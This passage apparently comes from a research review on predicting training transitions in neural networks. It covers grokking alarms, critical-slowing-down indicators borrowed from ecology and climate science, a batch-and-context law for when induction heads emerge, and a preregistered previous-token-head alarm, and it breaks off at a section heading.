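Forecasting worked well on familiar kinds of runs. A rule that combined several features predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps in advance, about 60% of the grokking delay, on seeds that Howe had not used to build it. It raised no alarms in runs where the network had learned the wrong structure. Howe then registered predictions for new runs before training them, including runs with the norm held at a new value. The median lead there was 18,000 steps, well above the required 5,200.

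Howe then built the rules on unmodified runs of the digit task and tested them on runs with interventions. The median lead of the alarm based on the weight norm fell to zero, and the combined rule also failed. A simpler probe, which measures only how much of the task's structure the network has formed, still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps. But it is prone to false alarms on runs that form the structure and never generalize.

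The same features caused both the low false-alarm rate and the failure. A network can form much of the right structure and still not generalize, so the structure probe alone can't tell a run that is about to succeed from one that is stuck. The combined rule separates them with context, mainly the weight norm. Suppose the norm stays high in every stuck run that the forecaster has seen. Requiring a low norm then removes the false alarms without missing any successful runs. The low norm isn't part of the ability, though. It only accompanied success under that training recipe. When an intervention holds the norm high and the network generalizes anyway, the requirement is never met and the alarm stays silent. (Truong and colleagues' runs with a high fixed norm would cause the same failure.)

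The structure probe still works when the training recipe changes because it measures something closer to the ability itself. Fitting a more complex rule to more unmodified runs would not solve the problem, because no network in those runs generalizes at a high norm. The forecaster needs either runs with the changed recipe or a reason from outside the fitted data to set a different limit.

Howe solves this by combining the structure probe with a range of norms at which generalization is possible, taken from earlier experiments that manipulated the norm. Under the same interventions, this rule gave a median lead of 12,400 steps, about 53% of the delay, and missed no transitions. This is probably the most promising result for grokking, but the rule requires knowing what blocks generalization on the task. The range also comes from the companion papers whose interventions the benchmark reuses,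 so the test is less independent than one on a new task.

Thresholds fitted on arithmetic did not transfer to digits, or vice versa. A forecaster would therefore have to recalibrate the alarm for each task, using runs in which the transition has already happened. Howe also reports that a label-free probe failed its registered confirmation test.

On one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms at or below 5%. The set included blocked runs, in which the network had formed the complete structure but still could not generalize. These runs showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before their transitions, so any threshold low enough to flag the successful runs also flagged the blocked ones. The result depends partly on the number of blocked runs, since with fewer than 20 a single false alarm exceeds 5%. It is still a serious problem for the commutator defect and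 ILDR, because their inventors developed them largely on modular arithmetic and have not tested them on blocked runs of this kind.

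## Critical slowing down as a warning of transitions

Researchers found the early signals of grokking by studying networks that grok, and thresholds fitted on one task did not transfer to another. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a more general warning sign that follows from the mathematics of how systems lose stability, and so might work for a lake, an ice sheet or a neural network.

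*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews critical slowing down as a warning of abrupt transitions. Many systems have a stable state to which they return after a small disturbance. If conditions change slowly, the pull back toward that state can weaken and finally vanish, and the system then shifts abruptly to a different state. Its average behavior may hardly change beforehand, but it takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. The most direct way to measure this is to disturb the system and time its recovery. That is impractical for most natural systems, so researchers look for the effects of slowing down on the fluctuations that occur anyway.

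### What slow recovery does to the fluctuations

Let *x* be the system's distance from its stable state, λ the rate at which it returns, and σ the strength of the random disturbances. The simplest model is

d*x* = −λ*x* d*t* + σ d*W*

where d*W* is random noise with mean zero and variance d*t*. The pull shrinks the average of *x*² at a rate of 2λ, and the noise adds σ² per unit of time. The two balance when

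variance = σ² / (2λ)

The autocorrelation measures how closely the state resembles its own past. Noise that arrives after a given moment is unrelated to the state at that moment, so the only link between the two is what remains of the old displacement after a time τ:

autocorrelation = e^(−λτ)

If λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, both quantities rise:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 5σ² | 50σ² |
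| Autocorrelation at lag one | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| Time for a disturbance to shrink by a factor of *e* | 10 | 100 |

A forecaster can compute variance and autocorrelation from a record of the system without a model of how it works, usually by removing the slow trend and calculating both in a moving window. A window of 1,000 time units covers 100 recovery times when the recovery rate λ is 0.1 but only ten when λ is 0.01, so the estimates become less reliable as the transition approaches. A longer window would help, but it would also mix old conditions with new ones.

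Ditlevsen and Johnsen argue in *Tipping points* (2010) that a warning counts only if the variance and autocorrelation both rise. The variance is σ²/2 times the recovery time 1/λ, where σ is the noise strength, so true slowing down must raise the variance in proportion to the recovery time, and it also raises the autocorrelation. If the noise doubles in strength instead, the variance quadruples but the autocorrelation doesn't change.

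The derivation assumes that the system fluctuates around a stable state. An outside condition, called the control parameter, must drift and reduce λ to zero, slowly enough that the system stays close to that state. The noise must be stationary, meaning that its strength doesn't change over time, and too weak to push the system out of the stable state before λ reaches zero.

### Failures in ecology and climate science

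The method has worked in at least one large experiment. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. However, the researchers knew in advance that they were pushing the lake toward a transition, which most forecasters don't know about their system.

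Transitions caused by noise give no such warning. Ditlevsen and Johnsen simulated a system with two stable states. When they slowly removed the state it occupied, variance and autocorrelation both rose before the jump. When they left the conditions constant and used stronger noise, the system eventually jumped by chance, and neither indicator rose beforehand. They then examined the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, a series of abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, in a high-resolution ice core. Neither indicator rose significantly before the events, and they concluded that chance fluctuations had caused the jumps, which would make them nearly unpredictable. (That conclusion is disputed. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, cite a later analysis that disagrees.)

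Even a system that loses stability can collapse without warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, studied model populations of predators and their prey, with the prey divided into juveniles and adults. When random disturbances affected only the juveniles, the usual indicators rose, but only in the juvenile numbers. They didn't rise at all when the same disturbances affected all three groups. In a system with several variables, the pull back to equilibrium weakens in one particular direction, and the slowing is visible only if the noise pushes the system in that direction. Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, likewise assume that only some parts of a network give good signals.

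Slowing down can also occur without any abrupt shift. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which a population declines smoothly as grazing increases, yet variance and autocorrelation rise and then fall. In another of their examples, the variance falls before a collapse. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs and never have a critical transition.

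Researchers often choose historical records because they ended in a transition, and this selection introduces another bias. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, analyzed simulated systems that had jumped purely by chance and found a higher rate of false positives in the common indicators. This is probably because a chance jump takes a series of disturbances in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery. The same bias could affect any signal tested mainly on networks that went on to grok.

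*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) measured how often warning signals give false alarms when the threshold is set to catch 90% of approaching transitions. Variance gave false alarms in 49% of cases in a simulation and 81% in data from a chemostat, a vessel for growing microbes under controlled conditions. Comparing a fitted model of a stable system with a fitted model of a deteriorating one gave false alarms in 55% and 35% of cases, respectively. These rates are far too high for an alarm that would interrupt an expensive training run.

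### From a warning to a date

Forecasters can predict the time of the transition by extrapolating λ to zero, but the result depends on the type of transition, which they usually don't know. Suppose λ has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05 over the last 1,000 steps. If it falls in a straight line, it will reach zero in another 1,000 steps. But in the standard model of an abrupt shift, a stable and an unstable state merge and disappear, and a steady drift in conditions makes λ² fall in a straight line, at least near the end. Since λ² has fallen from 0.01 to 0.0025, only about 333 steps remain.

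Noise makes the timing even more uncertain, because it often triggers the shift before λ reaches zero. Scheffer and colleagues concede that the moment of a transition remains difficult to predict. Fifteen years later, Masuda still wrote in *Predicting Tipping Points in Complex Systems* (2024) that warning signals can rarely give the exact time. Masuda was introducing work by Zijia Liu and colleagues, who had trained a neural network on examples to predict when a transition will occur and tested it on simulations and on vegetation data from Central Africa.

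Learned detectors can fail on systems they weren't trained on, though. Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, trained networks to predict whether a simulated system was approaching a transition. The networks did very well on the system they were trained on, but some did no better than chance on a different one.

### Whether training meets the conditions

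Many training plateaus are unstable. In the solved models, the network leaves a saddle, where the loss surface already curves downward in some direction, and Sahasrabudhe measured negative curvature on a plateau in a small transformer. At fixed settings, the network can therefore leave without any restoring rate first falling to zero.

The two-layer linear network shows this exactly. Its weights *a* and *b* have to reach a product of *s*, and with learning rate η their difference and sum obey

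(*a* − *b*)′ = −η(*s* − *ab*)(*a* − *b*)

(*a* + *b*)′ = η(*s* − *ab*)(*a* + *b*)

On the plateau, *ab* is close to zero, so the difference between *a* and *b* shrinks and their sum grows, both at the nearly constant rate η*s*. The restoring rate falls only once *ab* approaches *s*, when the loss is already dropping. It is proportional to the square root of the loss, ½(*s* − *ab*)², so measuring it gives no information beyond the loss curve. The variance along the unstable direction might still trigger a warning, because any displacement keeps growing there, but that growth is the escape itself.

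The noise is a problem even when the network does sit in a stable state. Take one direction in which the loss surface has upward curvature *h*, and let *g* be the typical size of the random error in the gradient. Plain gradient descent with small steps then has λ = η*h* and σ = η*g*, which gives

variance = η*g*² / (2*h*)

Most training runs lower the learning rate over time. If the schedule cuts η tenfold, so that η*h* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the lag-one autocorrelation rises from 0.905 to 0.990, exactly as it would if the stable state were disappearing. The variance falls tenfold, however, so requiring both indicators to rise would prevent this false alarm. Measuring time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate would also prevent it.

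The noise *g* also changes. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance, a measure of how much gradients vary, rose early in training and then kept oscillating. If *g* grows while the schedule lowers η, variance and autocorrelation can both rise even though the loss surface hasn't changed.

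The same paper reviews measurements in which the largest curvature of the loss grew steadily and then fluctuated around a critical threshold, which is 2/η for plain gradient descent. Above the threshold, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous one. So training can approach a real loss of stability, but just below the threshold the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other, and the autocorrelation approaches −1 instead of 1. This kind of instability depends on the step size and may have nothing to do with a new ability.

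The variance of the training loss is the easiest quantity to monitor, but in this simple model it gives no warning. A displacement *x* adds ½*hx*² to the loss, and this averages η*g*²/4, which doesn't depend on the curvature *h*. As the surface flattens, the weights wander farther, but a given displacement raises the loss less, so the fluctuations in the loss become slower without becoming larger. To get a warning from variance, one would have to track the weights or activations along the right direction, which isn't known beforehand in a network with millions of weights.

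Researchers can copy a training run, which they can't do with a lake. They could duplicate a checkpoint, disturb one copy slightly, and continue training both copies on the same batches in the same order. Most of the noise would then cancel, and the rate at which the copies converge would measure recovery directly. If they moved apart, that would mean the state was already unstable. The test takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training while it lasts, and it doesn't require the noise to be stationary.

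A training run with fixed settings has no external control parameter that drifts. The weight norm might serve as one, since weight decay slowly shrinks it during grokking, and so might a regularizer (a penalty on large weights, for example) that the training program changes on a schedule. The norm is a doubtful candidate. When Truong and colleagues held it fixed, networks generalized at every value tested, though later at higher values, so there is no sign of a critical norm at which the memorized solution suddenly loses stability. A scheduled regularizer is more promising because theory predicts what should happen as it changes.

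### Which transitions should give a warning

In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) study networks whose training loss combines prediction error with a penalty on complexity. They prove that competition between the two causes a second-order transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in networks with more than one. In a second-order transition, the best solution changes continuously from one that has learned nothing, whereas in a first-order transition it changes abruptly.

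A small example shows what this implies for warnings. Let a network with one hidden layer have just two weights, *a* and *b*, and let it minimize

½(1 − *ab*)² + ½β(*a*² + *b*²)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Near zero, the sum *a* + *b* shrinks at a rate of β − 1, measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate. If β starts high and slowly falls, the restoring rate reaches zero at β = 1. Between β = 1.1 and β = 1.01 it goes from 0.1 to 0.01, so with constant noise the variance along this direction rises tenfold, just as in the table. All the conditions hold, and the warning should appear.

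But here the warning comes before a gradual gain, not an abrupt one. Below β = 1 the best solution has *ab* = 1 − β, so at β = 0.9 the network has learned only a tenth of the target.

With two hidden layers there are three weights, and the network minimizes

½(1 − *abc*)² + ½β(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²)

Near zero, the error term now pushes on each weight in proportion to the product of the other two, which is negligible when all three are small. Each weight therefore shrinks at a rate of β. A solution that has learned half of the target becomes the best one when β falls below about 0.40, but the untrained state is still stable then, with a restoring rate that is also 0.40. The network stays in the untrained state until a disturbance is large enough to carry it over the barrier between the two solutions. At β = 0.1, the disturbance must raise each weight to about 0.1.

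This jump is abrupt, and the indicators are of very little use for predicting when it will happen. Recovery slows as β falls, but the restoring rate always equals β, which the forecaster already knows from the training settings. The time of the jump depends on the noise and the size of the weights.

The reverse transition should give a warning. If the three-weight network has learned the target and β then rises slowly, the learned solution gradually loses stability and disappears at β ≈ 0.47, where its restoring rate reaches zero. Critical slowing down may therefore give better warning when a network is about to lose an ability under increasing regularization than when it is about to gain one.

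All of this applies to runs in which the penalty changes slowly. In an ordinary run of the two-weight network, β is constant and well below 1, so the untrained state is already an unstable saddle at the first step, and no loss of stability occurs during training.

### Tests on training runs

Few studies have directly tested whether critical slowing down warns of transitions in training, and the three closest results don't report how early the warning comes within a run or how often it is a false alarm. There is more research on "criticality" in neural networks, but much of it uses the word in a different sense. For example, *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) examines whether signals die out or explode as they pass through the layers of trained image classifiers, which doesn't indicate whether a transition in training is approaching.

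*Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) compares networks of different widths trained on chorales and finds that training slows as the width decreases toward a critical value. The inverse of the time needed to reach a given loss falls almost linearly with width, and extrapolating this trend gives an infinite training time at the critical width. The pattern held for a second set of 100 chorales. A forecaster could use runs on wider networks to predict whether a narrower one will ever reach the target loss. However, this prediction depends on the extrapolation, and the method doesn't provide a warning during a run.

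*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) generated text from checkpoints of a language model at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is) and tracked how the probability of a proper noun changes along the text. At intermediate temperatures, this probability took longer to settle as training progressed. The slowing appeared at about step 100, the same stage as the transition, so the checkpoints show no advance warning. The slowing is also in the generated text, so it doesn't measure how quickly the weights recover from a disturbance.

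A related indicator is susceptibility, which measures how strongly a system responds to a small push. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) shows that susceptibility rises steeply before a network of linked nodes forms or loses its giant connected component, although in a finite network the transition is smoother and harder to locate. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that the connectivity between a neural network's neurons goes through a continuous transition early in training. Susceptibility peaked at the transition, so an alarm that waits for the peak would give no advance warning. An alarm that goes off during the rise would need a threshold, and testing it would require runs in which the transition is blocked. The transition came earlier at higher learning rates and was weaker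 in larger models.

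## Predicting induction heads from batch size, context length and data

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Their formation is a transition that comes so early and so regularly in language models that researchers have tried to predict its timing before training starts, from the training settings alone.

### How two heads continue a pattern

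Suppose a text begins "Ada Novak met Ada" and each word is one token. A good guess for the next token is "Novak". A transformer can produce it with two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The position of "Novak" then also holds the information that "Ada" came just before.
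2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token, the second "Ada", with the copied information at every earlier position. The match is at "Novak", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "Novak" into its output, which raises the probability of "Novak" as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in the training data. It normally takes at least two layers, because the second head depends on the output of the first.

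Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, detect induction heads with a prefix-matching score. They give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They then measure how much of a head's attention goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy, and average over the tokens. If the sequence has 50 tokens, the right target is always 49 positions back. A perfect induction head scores 1. Because the tokens are random, knowing common phrases doesn't raise the score.

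### An early jump at every size

Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning, the extent to which earlier text helps a model predict later text. They subtracted the loss on the 500th token of a passage from the loss on the 50th. In models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, this difference stayed below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 within a narrow window and then hardly changed. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. These changes did not occur in models with a single layer.

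Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the jump, at least in small models. Olsson and colleagues changed one-layer models so that attention to a position could also depend on the token before it, and these models then went through the jump too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For the large models, the only evidence is that the heads and the jump appear at the same time, based on about 15 checkpoints per model.

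The jump came at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the main comparison and at 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Size made so little difference that a small model's run would have predicted the timing in a large one fairly well. But other researchers have seen induction heads after as few as 64 million tokens, so something other than size must affect when they form.

### A law with two settings

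Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size *B* (the number of text sequences in each training step) and context length *C* (the number of tokens in each sequence) predict when induction heads emerge. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each, and recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each of 30 checkpoints. They fitted three straight segments to this curve, for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the final plateau, and defined the onset as the point where the first two meet. The onset is therefore the start of the rise, before the model has a working induction head.

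They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 at a context length of 1,024, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 at a batch size of 16. Larger batches and longer contexts both brought the onset forward, measured in steps. Shorter contexts also made the score rise more slowly, and with 16 tokens or fewer no induction head formed. The fitted law for the number of steps is

*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

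Each step processes *B* × *C* tokens, so the onset in tokens is

*N* = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before an induction head forms by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the steps by 35% but raises the tokens by 30%. An induction head therefore doesn't form after a fixed number of steps or tokens.

The fit covers 35 models, 29 trained for the study and six from the public Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The predicted and observed onsets, measured in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986. Model size had no significant effect, with a fitted exponent of −0.003. But the exponent's 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.125, so a model 100 times as large could make the transition in about half as many steps, or in almost 1.8 times as many.

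For six combinations of settings, Aoyama and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds. Their averages allow a direct comparison with the law:

| Batch size | Context length | Measured onset (steps) | Onset from the law (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
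| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

The errors range from 2% to 37%, which is good for a formula that uses no measurements from the run itself. The two largest come from a bend in the data that a power law can't fit, not from random variation between seeds, which agreed to within about 5% at those settings. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context brought the onset forward by 11% instead of the predicted 35%, and going from a batch size of 128 to 512 brought it forward by 16% instead of 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that beyond a certain batch size, more examples per step no longer improve the gradient much.

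### What a correlation of 0.986 promises

The Pythia models were trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048. For all six sizes, the law predicts that induction heads begin to form at about step 390, or 0.82 billion tokens.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, an unreviewed single-author preprint, provides measurements for the Pythia model with a billion parameters. Xu divides a head's attention to the correct token by its average attention to other tokens. After 1.1 billion tokens, this ratio was only 3.9 for the head that later became the strongest. After 2.1 billion, the best head had reached 125. In Xu's 256-token sequences, the first value corresponds to about 1.5% of the head's attention and the second to a third or more. So most of the rise happened between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, and the law's date is too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. (This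 isn't even a held-out test, since the Pythia models are among the 35 in the fit.)

The definition of onset accounts for much of this gap. With the score still near zero at 1.1 billion tokens and high at 2.1 billion, a three-segment fit would probably put the first corner close to 1.1 billion, which leaves the law about a quarter too early. The rest is the time the score takes to climb. Xu's own criterion, a ratio of at least 50, gives a much later date of 6.3 billion tokens for the strongest head, mainly because the ten checkpoints used for that comparison include none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. (One table in the preprint has a head passing at 0.5 billion, which conflicts with the other figures.)

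Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the same formula to the accuracy with which a model completes a repeated random sequence, and this gave a different law. For Pythia, the accuracy version gives a transition point of 0.95 billion tokens, similar to that of the prefix-matching version. But with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 64, it gives about 83,000 steps, more than five times as many as the prefix-matching version.

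Errors of this size are compatible with a correlation of 0.986 because a correlation on a logarithmic scale compares the errors with the total spread of the onsets, which is very wide here. If onsets typically differ from their average by a factor of four, a correlation of 0.986 leaves a typical error of about 26%. Doubling every prediction wouldn't change the correlation. The comparison in tokens also favors the law, because predicted and observed tokens both contain the known product *B* × *C*, which varied by a factor of about 4,000 between runs.

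Predicting the onset step is the harder test. Aoyama and colleagues held out a fifth of the models at a time, and the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out models' onset steps. These figures probably overstate the law's accuracy somewhat, since the fitted set would often have included another model with the same batch size and context length as a held-out one.

The small models of Olsson and colleagues provide a test of the law outside the data used to fit it. They trained on about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192, which makes the batch size about 128. For these values, the law gives an onset at 0.37 billion tokens, but the jump came at 1 to 3 billion. The context was four times as long as any in the fit, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may well have delayed the heads. The law has no term for the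 learning rate, and Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate in all their runs. A forecaster could reasonably use the law to choose which checkpoints to save, but would need a few small runs with the same learning-rate schedule to predict the onset itself.

### Why longer contexts can also delay the heads

The law's negative exponent for context length seems to contradict the theory. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyze a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They prove that training stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space and observe that three of these account for the induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time until the head emerges grows as the square of the context length. This exponent of 2 is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured for the number of pairs in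 associative recall.

Aoyama and colleagues reconcile the results by separating three effects of a longer context: it adds tokens to each step, contains more repetition to learn from, and makes the right token harder to find among the others. The artificial tasks mostly isolate the third effect, while in ordinary text the first two seem to dominate at moderate lengths. Once the first two level off, the third could outweigh them, so that longer contexts delay the onset. Some of the runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens hint at this reversal, but the researchers say it is unclear whether the reversal is systematic and whether harder retrieval causes it. If their explanation is right, the law applies only up to some context length, and many current models train on much longer sequences.

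### How much repetition the data need

A longer context changes both the number of tokens per step and the amount of repetition. To separate the two, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch size and the context length (at 64) and varied the share of natural-text passages that contained a repeated bigram (a pair of neighboring tokens). More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher but had no significant effect on the onset. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated bigram, no induction head formed.

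More repetition clearly went with a faster rise, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The relationship with onset is less clear. Its rank correlation of −0.64 suggests earlier onsets with more repetition, and with so few runs, even a real effect of that size could fail to reach significance. Repetition did shorten the plateau in the associative-recall experiments of Zucchet and colleagues.

A second experiment concerns whether a head forms at all. It uses two properties of the data:

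- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence.
- **Reliability** is how often such a repeated token is followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four repeats are followed by the same token as before (A by B, and E by F), so the reliability is 0.5.

Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of web text, imposed different values of the two properties on the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models. Induction heads formed only when both values were high enough. The fitted boundary, where the best head reaches a score of 0.5, is

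reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The reliability has to be about 89% at a frequency of 1%, 37% at 10%, and 20% at 50%. Reliability matters more than frequency, which makes sense because a model that copies from unreliable repeats is usually wrong.

This boundary, which uses the data alone, doesn't correctly predict whether the transition will happen in natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, passages of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 17% and an average reliability of 7%. The boundary requires a reliability of about 30% at that frequency, yet induction heads formed. This is probably because repetition in natural text varies between tokens, while the artificial text has the same repetition rate for every token. In natural text, a name or technical term often comes back with the same continuation, but a word like "the" rarely does. Aoyama and colleagues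 leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of language.

In a third experiment, they built nine artificial languages to test what else matters. When the next token didn't depend on the current one, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, however much repetition they imposed, though other measures still showed some induction-like behavior. When it did, heads always formed if repetition was frequent and reliable. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed in only one language. That language had groups of similar tokens and, like natural language, a few very common tokens and many rare ones.

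The failed runs may be the most useful result of these experiments for forecasters. Training an otherwise ordinary transformer on data below the boundary produces runs in which the transition is blocked.

### Attention sinks are a separate transition

During training, many attention heads in language models become attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Xu tracked induction heads and attention sinks in three models, each with about a billion active parameters, to see whether the two form together.

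Induction heads and attention sinks clearly form at different times in two of the models. OLMo 1B had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but half of its heads were sinks only by 264 billion. OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, had induction heads at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, and half of its heads were sinks by 419 billion. In Pythia, the first sinks and the first heads above Xu's threshold appear at the same checkpoint, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether one came first. Each model is a single run, so the exact token counts may differ with another seed.

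The distinction matters for any warning signal that responds to specialization in general. Xu computes one from the number of independent directions in which a head's outputs vary. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this number jumped from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, before the head began to favor the correct token. But the signal also rises in heads that become sinks, so it doesn't indicate which transition is coming.

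Xu also found that the set of induction heads changes after the onset. Of the heads that were induction heads either when the circuit first passed the threshold or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. Two of OLMoE's strongest early induction heads had lost the pattern almost completely by the end. A monitor should therefore track the best score over all heads, as Aoyama and colleagues do, instead of the score of one head chosen in advance.

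### What has to be in place first

The batch-and-context law describes when induction heads form but doesn't explain why they take that long. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in small transformers that label an item using two labeled examples in the context. The models first stalled at about 50% accuracy because they had learned to narrow the five possible labels to the two in the context, but not to pick the right one. The plateau ended when induction heads formed in the second layer.

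To find out what delayed the induction heads, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues clamped parts of the circuit, fixing selected activations during training as if those parts had already been learned, and let the model learn the rest. This separates three parts that normally develop together: attending to the previous token, matching the current token against earlier ones, and copying the result. Each is of little use without the others. The theory of sparse attention describes a similar dependence, but between fewer parts.

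The parts of the circuit may become visible at different times. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy on repeated sequences always improved after the prefix-matching score did, and they note that Reddy (2024) reported the same order in a classification task. The previous-token head might give an even earlier signal, since the induction head needs it to find a match. Xu's checkpoints don't show which of these two heads forms first, partly because the checkpoints are so far apart and partly because Xu's milestone requires 30 previous-token heads, while the circuit needs only one.

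## Predicting induction heads run by run from an earlier attention head

The batch-and-context law predicts the same onset for every run with the same settings, so it can't predict which of two seeds will form induction heads first. The previous-token head might help. If it always forms before the induction head that depends on it, its appearance could signal in each run that an induction head will form. Howe tests this idea in the second half of the unreviewed, single-author preprint that contains the grokking benchmark, using small two-layer transformers trained on synthetic languages, all on one consumer graphics card.

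### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

In Howe's main language, the current token alone sets the probabilities for the next one. Stretches of text also repeat within each sequence, at varying distances. If the distance were constant, a head could copy from a fixed number of positions back without matching anything. Howe's first design allowed this shortcut, and a trial run exposed it.

Thirty runs used this language and the same configuration, differing only in seed. Howe added 15 blocked runs. Ten trained on the same language without repetition, so induction could not improve the model's predictions. The other five used models with only one layer, too few for an induction head.

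Howe defines the onset using the copy advantage, which is how much better a model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. The onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations with an advantage of at least 2 nats, the unit of loss. At 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token about seven times as much probability as it did the first time. The alarm goes off when any head in the first layer puts at least 10% of its attention on the previous token.

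That is an early sign of the circuit, not a finished part. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* divides the circuit into five steps, and this sign covers only the first.

There is good evidence that induction heads in trained language models read from previous-token heads. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, calculated from the weights how strongly six induction heads in GPT-2 and a Pythia model read from each earlier head. The main previous-token head ranked first for all six. In three models, disabling the part of a previous-token head's attention that tracks relative position eliminated induction. Li also looked for an even earlier sign in the weights of previous-token heads, but the pattern appeared only when their behavior did.

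### Equal rankings, unequal warning

All 30 runs made the transition, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm preceded it every time. The median lead was 975 steps (range 825 to 1,125), about 15% of the time to onset. The rank correlation between alarm and onset times was 0.977, with a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.995.

An alarm based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, and at worst it came 25 steps late. Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight, which favors the loss alarm, but seems to have chosen it for the best ranking. A higher threshold might have given an earlier, less precise alarm, so the loss may be able to give more than 50 steps of warning.

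The model's early behavior did not help predict the onset. The copy advantage rises slightly before it jumps, but the timing of this early rise had almost no relation to the onset (a rank correlation of −0.03).

Howe predicted that the onset would come 975 steps after the alarm and used 15 of the runs to calibrate a 90% interval around that prediction. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the onset in all 15 remaining runs. There was an even chance of this result, because with 15 calibration runs, the split-conformal method uses the largest of their 15 errors as the margin. All 15 held-out runs therefore fall inside the interval whenever the largest of the 30 errors is in the calibration half.

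A forecast that ignored the alarm and predicted step 6,525 for every run, the middle of the observed range, would have been wrong by up to 875 steps. Using the alarm reduced that margin to 150 steps.

### Frozen rules on new configurations

Howe then fixed the rule completely. The alarm threshold stayed at 10%, and the forecast was that the onset would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe published the rule before training the test runs and scored it once on each of two new configurations:

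| | Main runs | Wider model, less repetition | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that could make the transition | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Rank correlation | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.952 |
| Median lead (steps) | 975 | 1,012 | 988 |
| Onsets inside the interval | 15 of 15 held out | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms in blocked runs | 0 of 15 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The new language has the same kind of structure but different probabilities for which token follows which. The pass mark for the wider model, seven of ten, was low because a rule with a true coverage of 70% would reach it about two times in three. The results were well above that mark. Nineteen hits in 20 are compatible with a true coverage as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, but an interval only 300 steps wide would rarely do so well by luck.

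### A language built to defeat the alarm

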